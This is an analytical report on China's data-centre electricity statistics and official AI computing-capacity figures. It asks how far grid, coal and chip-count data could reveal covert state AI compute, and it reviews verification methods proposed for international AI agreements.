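AI sites also cost much more than mining sites. Frances cites the investment firm CoinShares, which estimates that infrastructure costs $0.7–1 million per megawatt for mining and $8–15 million for AI. For 4 GW, that is about $3–4 billion for mining and $32–60 billion for AI. A government could keep such spending out of its published budget, but it would still need far more equipment and skilled workers than the miners did.

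CoinShares also argues that miners can tolerate power interruptions that would be unacceptable for AI. If so, surplus power in places like Xinjiang would be less suitable for AI unless a steady supply backed it up. The difference is partly financial, because AI developers can restart training from a saved copy but lose money while their expensive chips are idle. A steady load would be weak evidence that a site was running AI rather than mining, since miners with reliable power also run their machines around the clock.

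## Conflicting official figures for data-centre electricity use

Estimates of electricity use by China's data centres in 2025 range from about 121 to 196 TWh, and the figures for earlier years don't form a believable series. Data centres are legal businesses with building permits and electricity accounts, so their power use ought to be much easier to count than that of Bitcoin miners, who have to hide.

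### Where the figures come from

*How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) traces the figure of 200 TWh for 2020, or 2.7% of national electricity use, to a 2021 article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. The State Council, China's cabinet, posted the article, which makes the number look more official than it is. Yuan cites a later government figure of 77 TWh for 2022, which is also an estimate rather than a sum of meter readings.

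*Cover Story* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026), an article from the Chinese business publisher Caixin, gives a series for electricity used by "computing" that rises from 82.4 TWh in 2019 to 196 TWh in 2025. The article doesn't say who compiled the series, but it quotes a forecast of the same quantity by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, so the series is probably CAICT's too.

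Yuan reports an International Energy Agency estimate that China's data centres used 100 TWh of electricity in 2024, while Caixin Global's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025) gives 140 TWh for the same year. The Caixin article quotes a Bloomberg analyst who expected use to reach 400 TWh by 2035, about four times the 2024 level, which implies roughly 100 TWh for 2024. In early 2025, Goldman Sachs put current use at 200 TWh.

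In May 2026 the NEA published its own total for computing centres' electricity use in 2025, 170 TWh, according to Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026). Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues at the research firm Rystad Energy forecast in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* that use would grow 19% a year to 289 TWh in 2030, which implies a lower 2025 total of about 121 TWh.

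| Year | TWh | Publisher | Stated scope |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 2019 | 82.4 | Caixin, probably from CAICT | "Computing" |
| 2020 | 200 | China Daily | Data centres |
| 2022 | 77 | Central government | Data centres |
| 2024 | 100 | IEA | Data centres |
| 2024 | 140 | Caixin Global | Data centres |
| Early 2025 | 200 | Goldman Sachs | Data centres |
| 2025 | about 121 | Rystad Energy (implied) | Data centres |
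| 2025 | 170 | NEA | Computing centres |
| 2025 | 196 | Caixin, probably from CAICT | "Computing" |

The 2020 figure is the outlier. If it and the 2022 figure were both right, electricity use would have fallen by more than 60% in two years. But the number of server racks had been growing by over 30% a year, according to the government's annual report on digital development, *数字中国发展报告（2022年）* (2023).

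The government's figures for 2022 and 2025 are more consistent. Electricity use rose by a factor of 2.2 between those years, while the number of standard racks rose by a factor of 2.1, from 6.5 million at the end of 2022 to 13.73 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 rack count comes from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The similar growth is mildly reassuring, unless officials estimated electricity use from the number of racks, in which case the two would match automatically.

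The Caixin series is harder to reconcile with either. Steady growth from 82.4 to 196 TWh would put 2022 at about 127 TWh, two-thirds above the government's figure. Caixin also puts the 2019 figure at 1.3% of national electricity use, which implies a national total of about 6,340 TWh, while China Daily's 2.7% for 2020 implies about 7,410 TWh. For both percentages to be right, national use would have had to grow by at least 10% in the first year of the pandemic, even allowing for rounding, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

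Forecasts for 2030 differ even more. Rystad expects 289 TWh, CAICT expects 500 TWh and possibly 700, and the NEA expects 800. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie raised its forecast from 479 to 774 TWh within a year, according to TechRadar's *China’s data centres will reportedly use more power than South Korea*.

### What counts as a data centre

Official figures may differ partly because some leave out cooling and other overhead. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. China's average PUE was 1.42 in mid-2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). At that ratio, an estimate that left out the overhead would be about 30% too low, giving 120 TWh instead of 170 TWh. This would not be enough to explain the difference between 200 TWh for 2020 and 77 TWh for 2022.

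Telecom equipment could make a bigger difference. Government estimates put the whole digital industry's electricity use at about 370 TWh in 2022, almost five times the figure for data centres alone. China had 2.31 million 5G base stations at the end of that year. If each drew 2.5 kilowatts on average, a rough assumption, they used about 51 TWh. Adding that to the government's 77 TWh for data centres gives 128 TWh, close to what the Caixin series implies for 2022. The match may be a coincidence, but the total changes substantially depending on whether "computing" includes telecom equipment.

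Global figures also depend on what is counted. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* quotes IEA estimates for 2022 of 240–340 TWh for data centres, 260–360 TWh for networks and 100–150 TWh for cryptocurrency. Together these come to 600–850 TWh, about two and a half times the figure for data centres alone.

Server rooms inside offices, hospitals and factories are the hardest to classify. am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* (2026) describes the load in the NEA's report as "data centres and server systems", a phrase that might include some of these rooms. Regulators pay more attention to large sites. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections, for example, check computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks against energy limits, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026).

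### Rack counts and meter readings

Researchers can estimate data-centre electricity from the equipment up or from the electricity system down. To do the first, they multiply the number of racks by the power each can draw, the share of that power it actually uses, and the PUE. China's official count uses standard racks, normally defined as 2.5 kilowatts of equipment. The 6.5 million racks of 2022 could therefore draw 16.3 GW, or about 213 TWh a year with a PUE of 1.5. The answer then depends on how heavily operators used them:

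| Average load on the racks, 2022 | Electricity, TWh |
|---|---:|
| 36% | 77 |
| 60% | 128 |
| 90% | 192 |

Two analysts can honestly publish electricity-use figures for the same racks that differ by a factor of two. Wang, Han and Wei (2025) report in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* that the utilisation of computing equipment ranges from under 10% to nearly 100%, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) from about 1.1 at the best large sites to more than 2.0 at some small ones. Some researchers start from server sales instead, but sales figures don't show which machines are idle or scrapped.

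Wang and colleagues note that published estimates of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2020 ranged from 196 to 1,200 TWh, a more than sixfold difference. The disagreement about China looks ordinary by comparison, and there is no need to assume that anyone falsified the figures.

Wang and colleagues warn that some operators may understate their electricity use because of costs or regulation. The Chinese government wanted large data centres to reach a PUE of 1.25 by 2025, and an operator could appear to meet that target by understating the electricity used for cooling.

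Meter readings avoid most of these problems, but only if somebody knows which meters belong to data centres. Some facilities share a meter with the rest of a building, and official statistics tend to put data centres into broad categories such as commercial users. China's two main grid companies could in principle register every large site, but Wang and colleagues found that the companies often learn about a project only when the developer applies for a connection. By then other agencies have approved the project, and the grid company must rely on the power demand the developer declares.

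Ireland's Central Statistics Office has produced better figures by adding up the meter readings of known data centres, which it identifies by searching meter records for their names and aliases, among other methods. It found that data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 18% in 2022. However, Ireland is a small country with far fewer sites to find than China.

Some Chinese cities and provinces also have site-level data. Data centres in Shenzhen used 273 million kilowatt-hours between 1 and 27 May 2026, an average of 0.42 GW, and the data for Guangdong province cover 307 individual data centres, according to a separate Huanqiu report. Zhao and colleagues report that computing in the northern city of Datong used more than 6 TWh in 2025 and accounted for 26.2% of the local grid's load. They also say grid operators lack a clear view of what happens inside private data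 centres, though a grid company can know how much electricity a site uses without that information.

### The NEA's monthly figure for data services

The NEA's monthly statistics also include a line for "internet data services" under the service sector. The 2026 figures below come from SMM's *China's charging services power consumption jumps 56.9%* (2026) for the first half, China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) for July, etnet's *《神州能源》內地9月全社會用電量同比增1.2%，充換電服務業用電量增57%* (2026) for September, World Journal's *中國10月全社會用電量 同比增長1.6%* (2026) for October, and etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026) for the ten-month total. The last column is each figure divided by its growth rate.

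| Internet data services | 2026, TWh | Growth on a year earlier | 2025, TWh (implied) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January–June | 49.4 | 44% | 34.3 |
| July | 9.9 | 40.1% | 7.1 |
| September | 9.8 | 35.4% | 7.2 |
| October | 9.9 | 34.7% | 7.3 |
| January–October | 89.2 | 40.8% | 63.4 |

The implied figures also show rapid growth during 2025, from an average of 5.7 TWh a month in the first half to 7.3 TWh in October. Some of the increase may have come from extra cooling, because much of eastern and central China was unusually hot that October. If November and December 2025 were like October, the total for the year was about 78 TWh.

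The NEA's other figure for 2025 is 170 TWh, more than twice as much. Both figures can be right if they cover different things. Chinese electricity statistics classify consumption by the user's industry, as in the Guangzhou Statistics Bureau's yearbook table, so a bank's data centre would normally count as finance and a carmaker's as manufacturing. Telecom companies, which run some of China's largest data centres, would probably appear under telecommunications. "Internet data services" would then cover mainly firms whose registered business is storing or processing data for others.

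This probably explains most of the missing 92 TWh, although the NEA has not published a reconciliation of the two figures. It also means that the monthly growth rate can change even if the number of servers stays the same. If a telecom company moved data centres that use 5 TWh a year into a subsidiary registered as a data-services firm, electricity use in the category would rise by about 6%, while the country's total would not change.

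The monthly series is useful for following a fast-growing industry, but it does not measure China's total data-centre electricity use. The NEA's 170 TWh is probably the best available figure for the total, because it is recent, comes from the agency that publishes the national electricity totals, and lies between the estimates from Rystad and Caixin. It could easily be 20 or 30% too high or too low.

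### Official counts of computing capacity

Officials also count how much computing China's data centres can do, usually in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, told a government press conference that China had 1,882 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" (computing for AI) at the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026).

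The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) noted that the ministry's figure was over 6,000 times China's capacity in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, and described a possible "dark pool" of computing. The comparison is misleading because the Top500 lists individual machines whose owners choose to submit a test result, while the ministry counted AI capacity across the whole country.

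The Top500 also tests supercomputers on 64-bit numbers, while the Chinese total is for 16-bit numbers (FP16), according to CGTN (2026). An AI chip can do many more 16-bit calculations per second because they are less precise, so a count of exaflops means little unless it states the precision.

| Date | EFLOPS | What officials counted |
|---|---:|---|
| 2020 | 135 | All computing |
| End of 2022 | 180 | All data centres in use |
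| June 2025 | 788 | AI computing |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 (implied) | AI computing |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | AI computing |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | AI computing |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | AI computing |

The 2020 figure comes from a Chinese white paper translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The September figures come from Tuttoggi.info's *Cina, aumenta il consumo di energia per auto elettriche e servizi dati* (2026), which reports growth of 146% in a year. The first two rows probably don't belong in the same series as the rest. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* puts China's computing power at 268 EFLOPS by 2024, but the figure for AI alone was nearly three times that by mid-2025. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit calculations would explain much of the jump.

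Even the newer figures show uneven growth. AI capacity rose by about 51% in the last quarter of 2025 and then by 18% in the first quarter of 2026. Companies may have switched on a lot of equipment before the end of the year, or officials may have added existing sites to the count.

Local officials have reasons to report high computing capacity. The Strategist describes provinces competing for data-centre investment with subsidies and tax breaks, until President Xi Jinping asked whether every province really needed to develop AI and computing. Guizhou, a poor province, reported more than 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly triple its 2024 figure, and set a target of 190 for 2026 (China Daily, 2026). Jiangsu, a much richer province, reported only 88 EFLOPS (Jiangsu provincial government, *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide*, 2026). The difference may well be real, since Guizhou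 is a national computing hub. But capacity figures lack the check that metering gives to electricity figures, because customers aren't billed by the exaflop.

### Do the computing and electricity figures fit together?

The electricity demand of 1,882 EFLOPS can be estimated with a few assumptions. One EFLOPS is 1,000 petaflops (PFLOPS). An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has a peak of about 0.99 PFLOPS at 16 bits, so the total equals about 1.9 million H100s. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per PFLOPS. Older chips need more power per PFLOPS, as do the weakened versions that Nvidia designed for China under American export controls.

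The calculation multiplies 1.882 million PFLOPS by the power needed per PFLOPS, the average server load, and the official PUE of 1.42. The power and load figures in the table are assumptions.

| Chips | Kilowatts per PFLOPS | Average load | Average GW | TWh a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All as efficient as the H100 | 1.3 | 50% | 1.7 | 15 |
| Mixed | 2.5 | 60% | 4.0 | 35 |
| Mostly older or weakened | 4.0 | 80% | 8.6 | 75 |

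Internet data services used an average of 11.4 GW in the first half of 2026, and all computing centres used an average of 19.4 GW in 2025. All three cases fit within both totals and leave power for ordinary servers. The official figures are therefore compatible, but the test is weak because the middle case would still fit if capacity were half or double the reported 1,882 EFLOPS.

The test helps to confirm that the ministry counted 16-bit rather than 32-bit calculations. An H100 has a 32-bit peak of only about 0.067 PFLOPS, so a 32-bit total would equal 28 million H100s. At half load they would draw about 25 GW including cooling, well above the 2025 average for all of China's computing centres combined. The test can't show which 16-bit peak officials used. Chip makers often quote a second one, twice as high, that applies only when a program can skip half the calculations. If officials added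 up those figures, the number of chips and their electricity use would both be half as large.

Growth rates seem to disagree more. In the year to September 2026, AI capacity grew by 146%, while electricity use by internet data services grew by 35%. But AI servers were only part of that load, drawing in the middle case 2.2 GW of the category's 10.1 GW in September 2025 and 5.5 GW of its 13.6 GW a year later. The rest of the load would have grown by about 4%, which is plausible. This calculation assumes that the category includes all the AI servers, which it almost certainly doesn't.

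Idle equipment could also explain slow growth in electricity use. The Strategist reports utilisation of only 20 to 30% at some data centres in western China, against a government goal of more than 60%. According to Zhao and colleagues, some centres reach 80% immediately while others stay at 10 to 20% for years. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025) found that use of AI computing centres varied widely, and said those led by local governments and state-owned investors in particular needed to become more useful. An idle server draws less power than a busy one but counts equally towards the national total of exaflops. A province's installed capacity, even if accurately reported, can therefore be a poor guide to how much computing it does.

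## What Chinese grid data can and cannot show about covert AI compute

AI chips need electricity, so analysts could use an accurate enough record of China's electricity use to set an upper limit on covert AI compute, meaning AI chips that the state runs but has not declared. The electricity China used in a year, minus every known use, is the most that hidden data centres could have consumed. This method is appealing because it doesn't require finding the data centres, and it would still work if the chips were spread over many small sites, since the total should include them all.

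The difficulty is that outsiders know neither the total nor the other uses exactly. The simplest version of the calculation considers only errors in the total. If the official figure leaves out a hidden load, and analysts trust that figure to within a relative error *e*, then

hidden average power ≤ *e* × annual electricity use ÷ 8,760 hours

### The limit for 2025

China used 10,368.2 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the NEA figure reported by S&P Global. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) rounded it to 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours. A 1% error in that total would be 104 TWh, or an average of 11.8 GW over the year's 8,760 hours.

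Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). At that rate, 11.8 GW would run about 9 million H100s. A single cluster of 100,000 would use 1.14 TWh a year, or about 0.01% of the national total.

| Error in the national total | TWh | Average GW | H100s it could run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
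| 3% | 311 | 35.5 | 27 million |
| 1% | 104 | 11.8 | 9.1 million |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 1.2 | 910,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.12 | 91,000 |

A 1 GW site running all year would use 8.76 TWh, or 0.08% of China's total. An error of 0.1% in that total would be enough to hide the site, and the evidence does not support China's electricity figures being nearly that accurate.

An error of 1% is a reasonable assumption. The electricity that the aluminium producer Weiqiao kept out of the first figures for 2014 was about 1.4% of national use, enough to run 7 million H100s. Even rounding 10,368.2 TWh to 10,400 TWh changes the total by enough to run 2.8 million H100s for a year.

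The 130 MW estimate seems to cover servers but not cooling. Adjusting for China's average PUE of 1.42 lowers the 1% limit from 9.1 million H100s to 6.4 million. The formula also averages power over a whole year, so it is less informative about a cluster that runs for only part of one. Training one model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days would use 0.28 TWh, or 0.003% of the annual total.

The limit on computing also loosens over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so the same computing would need about three-quarters less power after three years. China's total electricity use is also growing, which makes a site of any given size a smaller share of it. National use first passed 1,000 TWh in 1996, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). A 1 GW site would then have been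 almost 0.9% of the total. In 2025, national use grew by 5%, or an average of 56 GW.

### Electricity counted under another name

The formula covers only electricity that is missing from the total. A hidden data centre's electricity could instead be counted in the total but mislabelled, as most of the power used by China's Bitcoin miners probably is. Even a perfectly accurate total would not then reveal the data centre. The amount that could be hidden this way would depend on how well outsiders know what everyone else used.

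Suppose an analyst trusts the national total to within 1%, or 104 TWh, and can estimate all the known uses to within 3%, or about 311 TWh. If the two errors add up, the analyst who subtracts the known uses from the total could miss 415 TWh, an average of 47 GW. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and their combined error (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 328 TWh, or 37 GW. Better metering would hardly help, because even with a perfect total the analyst could still miss 35.5 GW.

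Estimating the known uses of electricity to within 3% would be difficult. An analyst could estimate smelters' electricity use from aluminium output, and use a similar method for steel and cement. But this approach doesn't work well for shops, offices and homes, or for factories that make thousands of different products.

Subtracting the official sector figures from total consumption cannot reveal a hidden data centre, because the sectors add up to the total by construction. For 2025, GMT8 Press' *In 2025, the total electricity consumption of the whole society increased* (2026) gives 149.4 TWh for agriculture and, once a misplaced decimal point is corrected, 6,636.6 TWh for industry and construction and 1,994.2 TWh for services. That leaves 1,588 TWh for households. If someone registered a hidden data centre as a factory, its power would be in the industrial figure and the remainder would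 still be zero.

Uncertainty about data centres' own electricity use could also hide covert compute. The lowest and highest estimates for 2025 differ by enough to run 6.6 million H100s. Undeclared AI chips could sit inside a declared data centre, and even a correct figure for the site's electricity use would not show which chips were using it. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, though that share has probably fallen since.

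### What the unassigned coal could have powered

A site that generated its own electricity could stay out of the grid data, but it would still need fuel, so coal supply might provide a second check. The 274 million tonnes of coal that had no recorded user in 2012 can be used to estimate how strong that check would be.

The 274 million tonnes equal about 196 million tonnes of coal equivalent at the standard factor for ordinary bituminous coal. A fairly efficient power station uses about 310 grams of coal equivalent per kilowatt-hour, so this coal would have produced roughly 630 TWh. That is 13% of the electricity China used in 2012, or an average of 72 GW. At the lower efficiency that Gosens and colleagues used for 2015, it would have produced about 550 TWh.

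Today, 72 GW would run 55 million H100s, far more than exist. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the leading designers' chips add up to 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. (An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing capacity equal to that of one H100.)

China's coal accounts can rule out little covert power generation. A 1 GW site needs about 3.8 million tonnes of coal a year, and the 2012 gap in the accounts was 72 times as large. Even the gap of 6 million tonnes in the revised accounts for 2013 would fuel about 1.6 GW. There is still no reason to think that China was secretly generating 72 GW in 2012. NBS later assigned the missing coal mostly to factories and other small users, and power stations generating that much would have needed a capacity of 90 GW even if they ran 80% of the time, which would be very hard to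 hide.

### From the national total to a single meter

The same cluster is much easier to see in data for a smaller area. The table shows what share of the load 100,000 H100s would take at each level. The provincial and county loads are averages, found by dividing the national total by 31 provinces and by about 2,800 counties and urban districts. The substation load is an assumption.

| Level | Average load | 1% of that load | Share taken by 100,000 H100s | Published? |
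|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Whole country | 1,184 GW | 11.8 GW | 0.01% | Monthly |
| Service sector | 228 GW | 2.3 GW | 0.06% | Monthly |
| Internet data services | 9 GW | 90 MW | 1.5% | Monthly |
| Average province | 38 GW | 380 MW | 0.3% | In yearbooks |
| Average county | 420 MW | 4 MW | 31% | In some places |
| Large substation | 200 MW | 2 MW | 65% | Not normally |
| Single meter | 130 MW | 1.3 MW | 100% | Not normally |

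The cluster is too small to stand out from ordinary changes in national, sector or provincial electricity use. Electricity use in services grew by 8.2% in 2025, according to CGTN's *China's power consumption hits record 10.4 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). That increase is equivalent to an average load of 17 GW, or about 130 such clusters.

The line for internet data services looks more sensitive, but someone running a covert site could simply register it as another kind of business.

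The cluster would raise a county's electricity use by 31%, which anyone following the figures would notice. However, a new aluminium smelter producing 84,000 tonnes a year would use the same amount of electricity, so the figures alone would not show what caused the increase. An investigator could use county data to decide where to look, but someone would still have to check what is there.

The most useful data would be the substation and meter readings that grid companies hold. But the more detailed the data, the more outsiders depend on the state to release them. A government hiding a data centre could withhold or change the figures for one county.

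Local data can reveal one large cluster, but not the same chips split across twenty small sites. Each site would have 5,000 H100s and draw about 6.5 MW, or 1.5% of an average county's load. The national total is far too coarse to reveal the chips in either case.

### Undercounting, local misreporting and central deception

China's energy figures can be wrong for three reasons. Statisticians may miss users whom nobody meant to hide (undercounting), companies or local officials may give the central government false figures (local misreporting), or the central government may know the right figure and publish a wrong one (central deception). A covert national AI programme would involve central deception.

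The historical cases mostly illustrate undercounting and local misreporting. The 2015 coal revision largely corrected undercounting. The cases of local misreporting are the small mines that closed only on paper in the late 1990s, Liaoning's false economic data, Weiqiao's missing electricity and, if the executives were right, the 2012 power figures. All of these cases misled the central government, among others.

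None of these is a documented case of the central government falsifying energy totals. The closest examples involve withholding information. NBS handled the 2015 revision quietly and at one point stopped publishing monthly coal figures, and the Shanghai reporting rules exempt the armed forces. Later data count against Derek Scissors's accusation that national statisticians smoothed the electricity figures.

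The central government's record gives some reason to doubt that it would falsify its electricity total. NBS has published corrections at awkward times, which a habitual deceiver would probably have avoided. A false total would also have to agree with records of generation, fuel and sales that many people keep. That would make a large deception risky, which is a fair argument against a hidden load of, say, 50 GW.

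The central government's past corrections of statistical errors are weak evidence against a hidden load of 1 GW. It made them because it needs true figures to run the country, but it could keep those figures and publish different ones. A central order to a state-owned grid company and a state-owned data centre would also remove the conflict of interest between buyer and seller that keeps metering accurate.

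The past record of China's electricity statistics is also weak evidence about whether the government would conceal AI data centres. Until recently China had little AI capacity to hide, so it would have published much the same figures whether or not it was willing to hide a data centre.

The available tests are too coarse to show whether official data conceal a covert AI site. Foreign trade data could reveal a slump that officials had hidden, but not a missing 0.08% of electricity. The ratio of coal to electricity output varied by up to one percentage point between 2015 and 2020, while 1 GW is only about 0.2% of coal-fired output. Officials also wouldn't need to falsify the total if it included the site's electricity under another industry.

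### Electricity data in proposals for AI agreements

Researchers who study how to verify international agreements on AI have proposed several uses for electricity data, none of which depends on the subtraction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most optimistic about these uses. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban the largest AI training runs and move AI chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues point out that electricity data are usually less sensitive than other intelligence, so countries can share them more easily.

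Under their plan, inspectors would use the data to find and investigate all sites with unusually high power use. They might, for example, visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data centre. This is a more realistic use of electricity data than setting a national limit, because the data would only have to identify large users, and an inspector can tell a smelter from a data centre on sight.

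Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful in international verification for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and give it no role for smaller ones. They are less enthusiastic about it for governments searching their own territory, even though a government can demand meter readings at home but not abroad. The likely reason is that governments have better tools at home, such as compulsory reporting and company sales records. Large sites also need transmission lines, which foreign inspectors can see in satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging.

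This part of their argument holds up fairly well even if the central government falsifies its data, because a government can change a statistic more easily than it can hide a power line. But the treaty would cover any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and 16 of them draw only about 20 kW. By their figures, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the proposed training limit in 12 days. That cluster would draw about 1.3 MW, so it could break the treaty and still be too small for power monitoring to find.

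Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine this weakness in more detail. They looked at how well each method of detection works as sites get smaller. Power monitoring means searching electricity records for a large, steady load that hardly changes between day and night, and it requires the utility to cooperate. The difficulty is that other users look similar:

| Size of site | Steady load | Who else has such a load |
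|---|---:|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone |

A utility can see a 10 MW load, but the size of the load alone does not show that the site is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which they think is probably too low because it misses Chinese sites. They also note that grid data would be useless for finding a site of any size that generates its own power off the grid.

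The apparent disagreement with Scher and colleagues about 10 MW sites comes from different assumptions about whether inspections are possible. If inspectors can visit a thousand sites, it matters little that most are ordinary industrial sites such as paper mills. An outsider with no right to inspect would be left with a long list of suspected sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest combining electricity records with satellite images. These may reveal a data centre that looks like a warehouse from above but uses far more power than a warehouse would, provided the utility has not falsified its records.

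Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on the chips instead. They argue that advances in distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, would allow a country to split a large cluster into groups of 5,000 chips, each drawing only as much power as about 5,500 American homes. They think a government determined to break an agreement would do this even if it made a training run 30% more expensive. The government could also supply some of the power itself. Reactors on American naval vessels, they note, can produce from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds.

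They consider chips a better target because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones, and each chip can be tracked from there. They would still pay some attention to data centres, and they list surveillance of power grids among the tools available to intelligence agencies. They also describe "power accounting", in which inspectors compare a declared data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. If 10,000 H100s should draw 13 MW and the site's meter shows 20 MW, inspectors have good reason to look for undeclared chips. The comparison is less informative when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers.

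*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying on six independent methods, so that a government would have to defeat all of them. The methods are security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

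Baker and colleagues would place sensors inside declared data centres to help check that the chips were doing the work their owners claimed. To find undeclared sites, they would rely more on people and on tracking chips, with satellite images and suppliers' records as supplements. They do not include national electricity statistics, even as a supplement.

People are a useful source because hundreds may work on a single large model, and others build and maintain the site, any of whom could disclose the project. Their willingness to talk would matter most if the central government directed the deception, since everyone who keeps the official records would be under orders. Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how reliable such disclosures would be if the team were small, carefully chosen and closely watched.

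### Comparing the grid limit with chip counts

China cannot run chips it doesn't have, so the number of chips in the country also limits how many it could be hiding. ChinaTalk's estimate, which seems to run to about the end of 2025, adds up every source it could find:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
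| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| **In China** | **about 1.8 million** | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **All** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

If China had hidden all of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory, and they were as efficient as H100s, they would draw about 2.4 GW, or 0.2% of China's electricity use. The national total would have to be accurate to within about 0.2% to rule out any hidden compute that the chip count does not already rule out.

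This comparison makes the grid data look slightly less useful than it is, because many of China's chips are less efficient than the H100. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but they use much more power than 224,000 H100s would. If the average chip needed three times as much power as an H100 for the same computing, the electricity total would have to be accurate to within 0.6%, which is still more accuracy than anyone can justifiably claim for it.

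The chip count has weaknesses too. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of all China's computing capacity, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of it. One new case can also change such estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused Supermicro executives of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

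The official count of AI computing provides a rough check. At the end of 2025 it was 1,590 EFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100s at 16 bits. That is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but the agreement could be luck, since ChinaTalk compares chips by their 8-bit performance and local officials have reasons to exaggerate capacity. If all three of ChinaTalk's categories of chips in China were at the top of their ranges, the total would be 3.0 million, and China could have about 1.4 million undeclared H100-equivalents. This limit is generous, because all three are unlikely to be so high at once, but it is still far below the 9 million that a 1% error in the electricity total would allow.

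Koopmanschap and Barten calculate a similar limit for the whole world. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster anywhere.

Chip counts are also harder for the Chinese government to falsify, at least for foreign chips, because it does not write Nvidia's accounts or American indictments. But Chinese companies made about half of the capacity in China, and estimates of their output come largely from their own reports, which the government could tell them to understate. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that no country could at present hide a whole factory making the most advanced chips, because such factories are so large and complex. Understating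 the output of a known factory would be easier, so chip counts will put a weaker limit on covert compute as China makes more of its own chips.

Neither limit covers all the computing that Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent more than a third of it abroad, where it runs on other countries' grids. ChinaTalk considers this its most uncertain figure.
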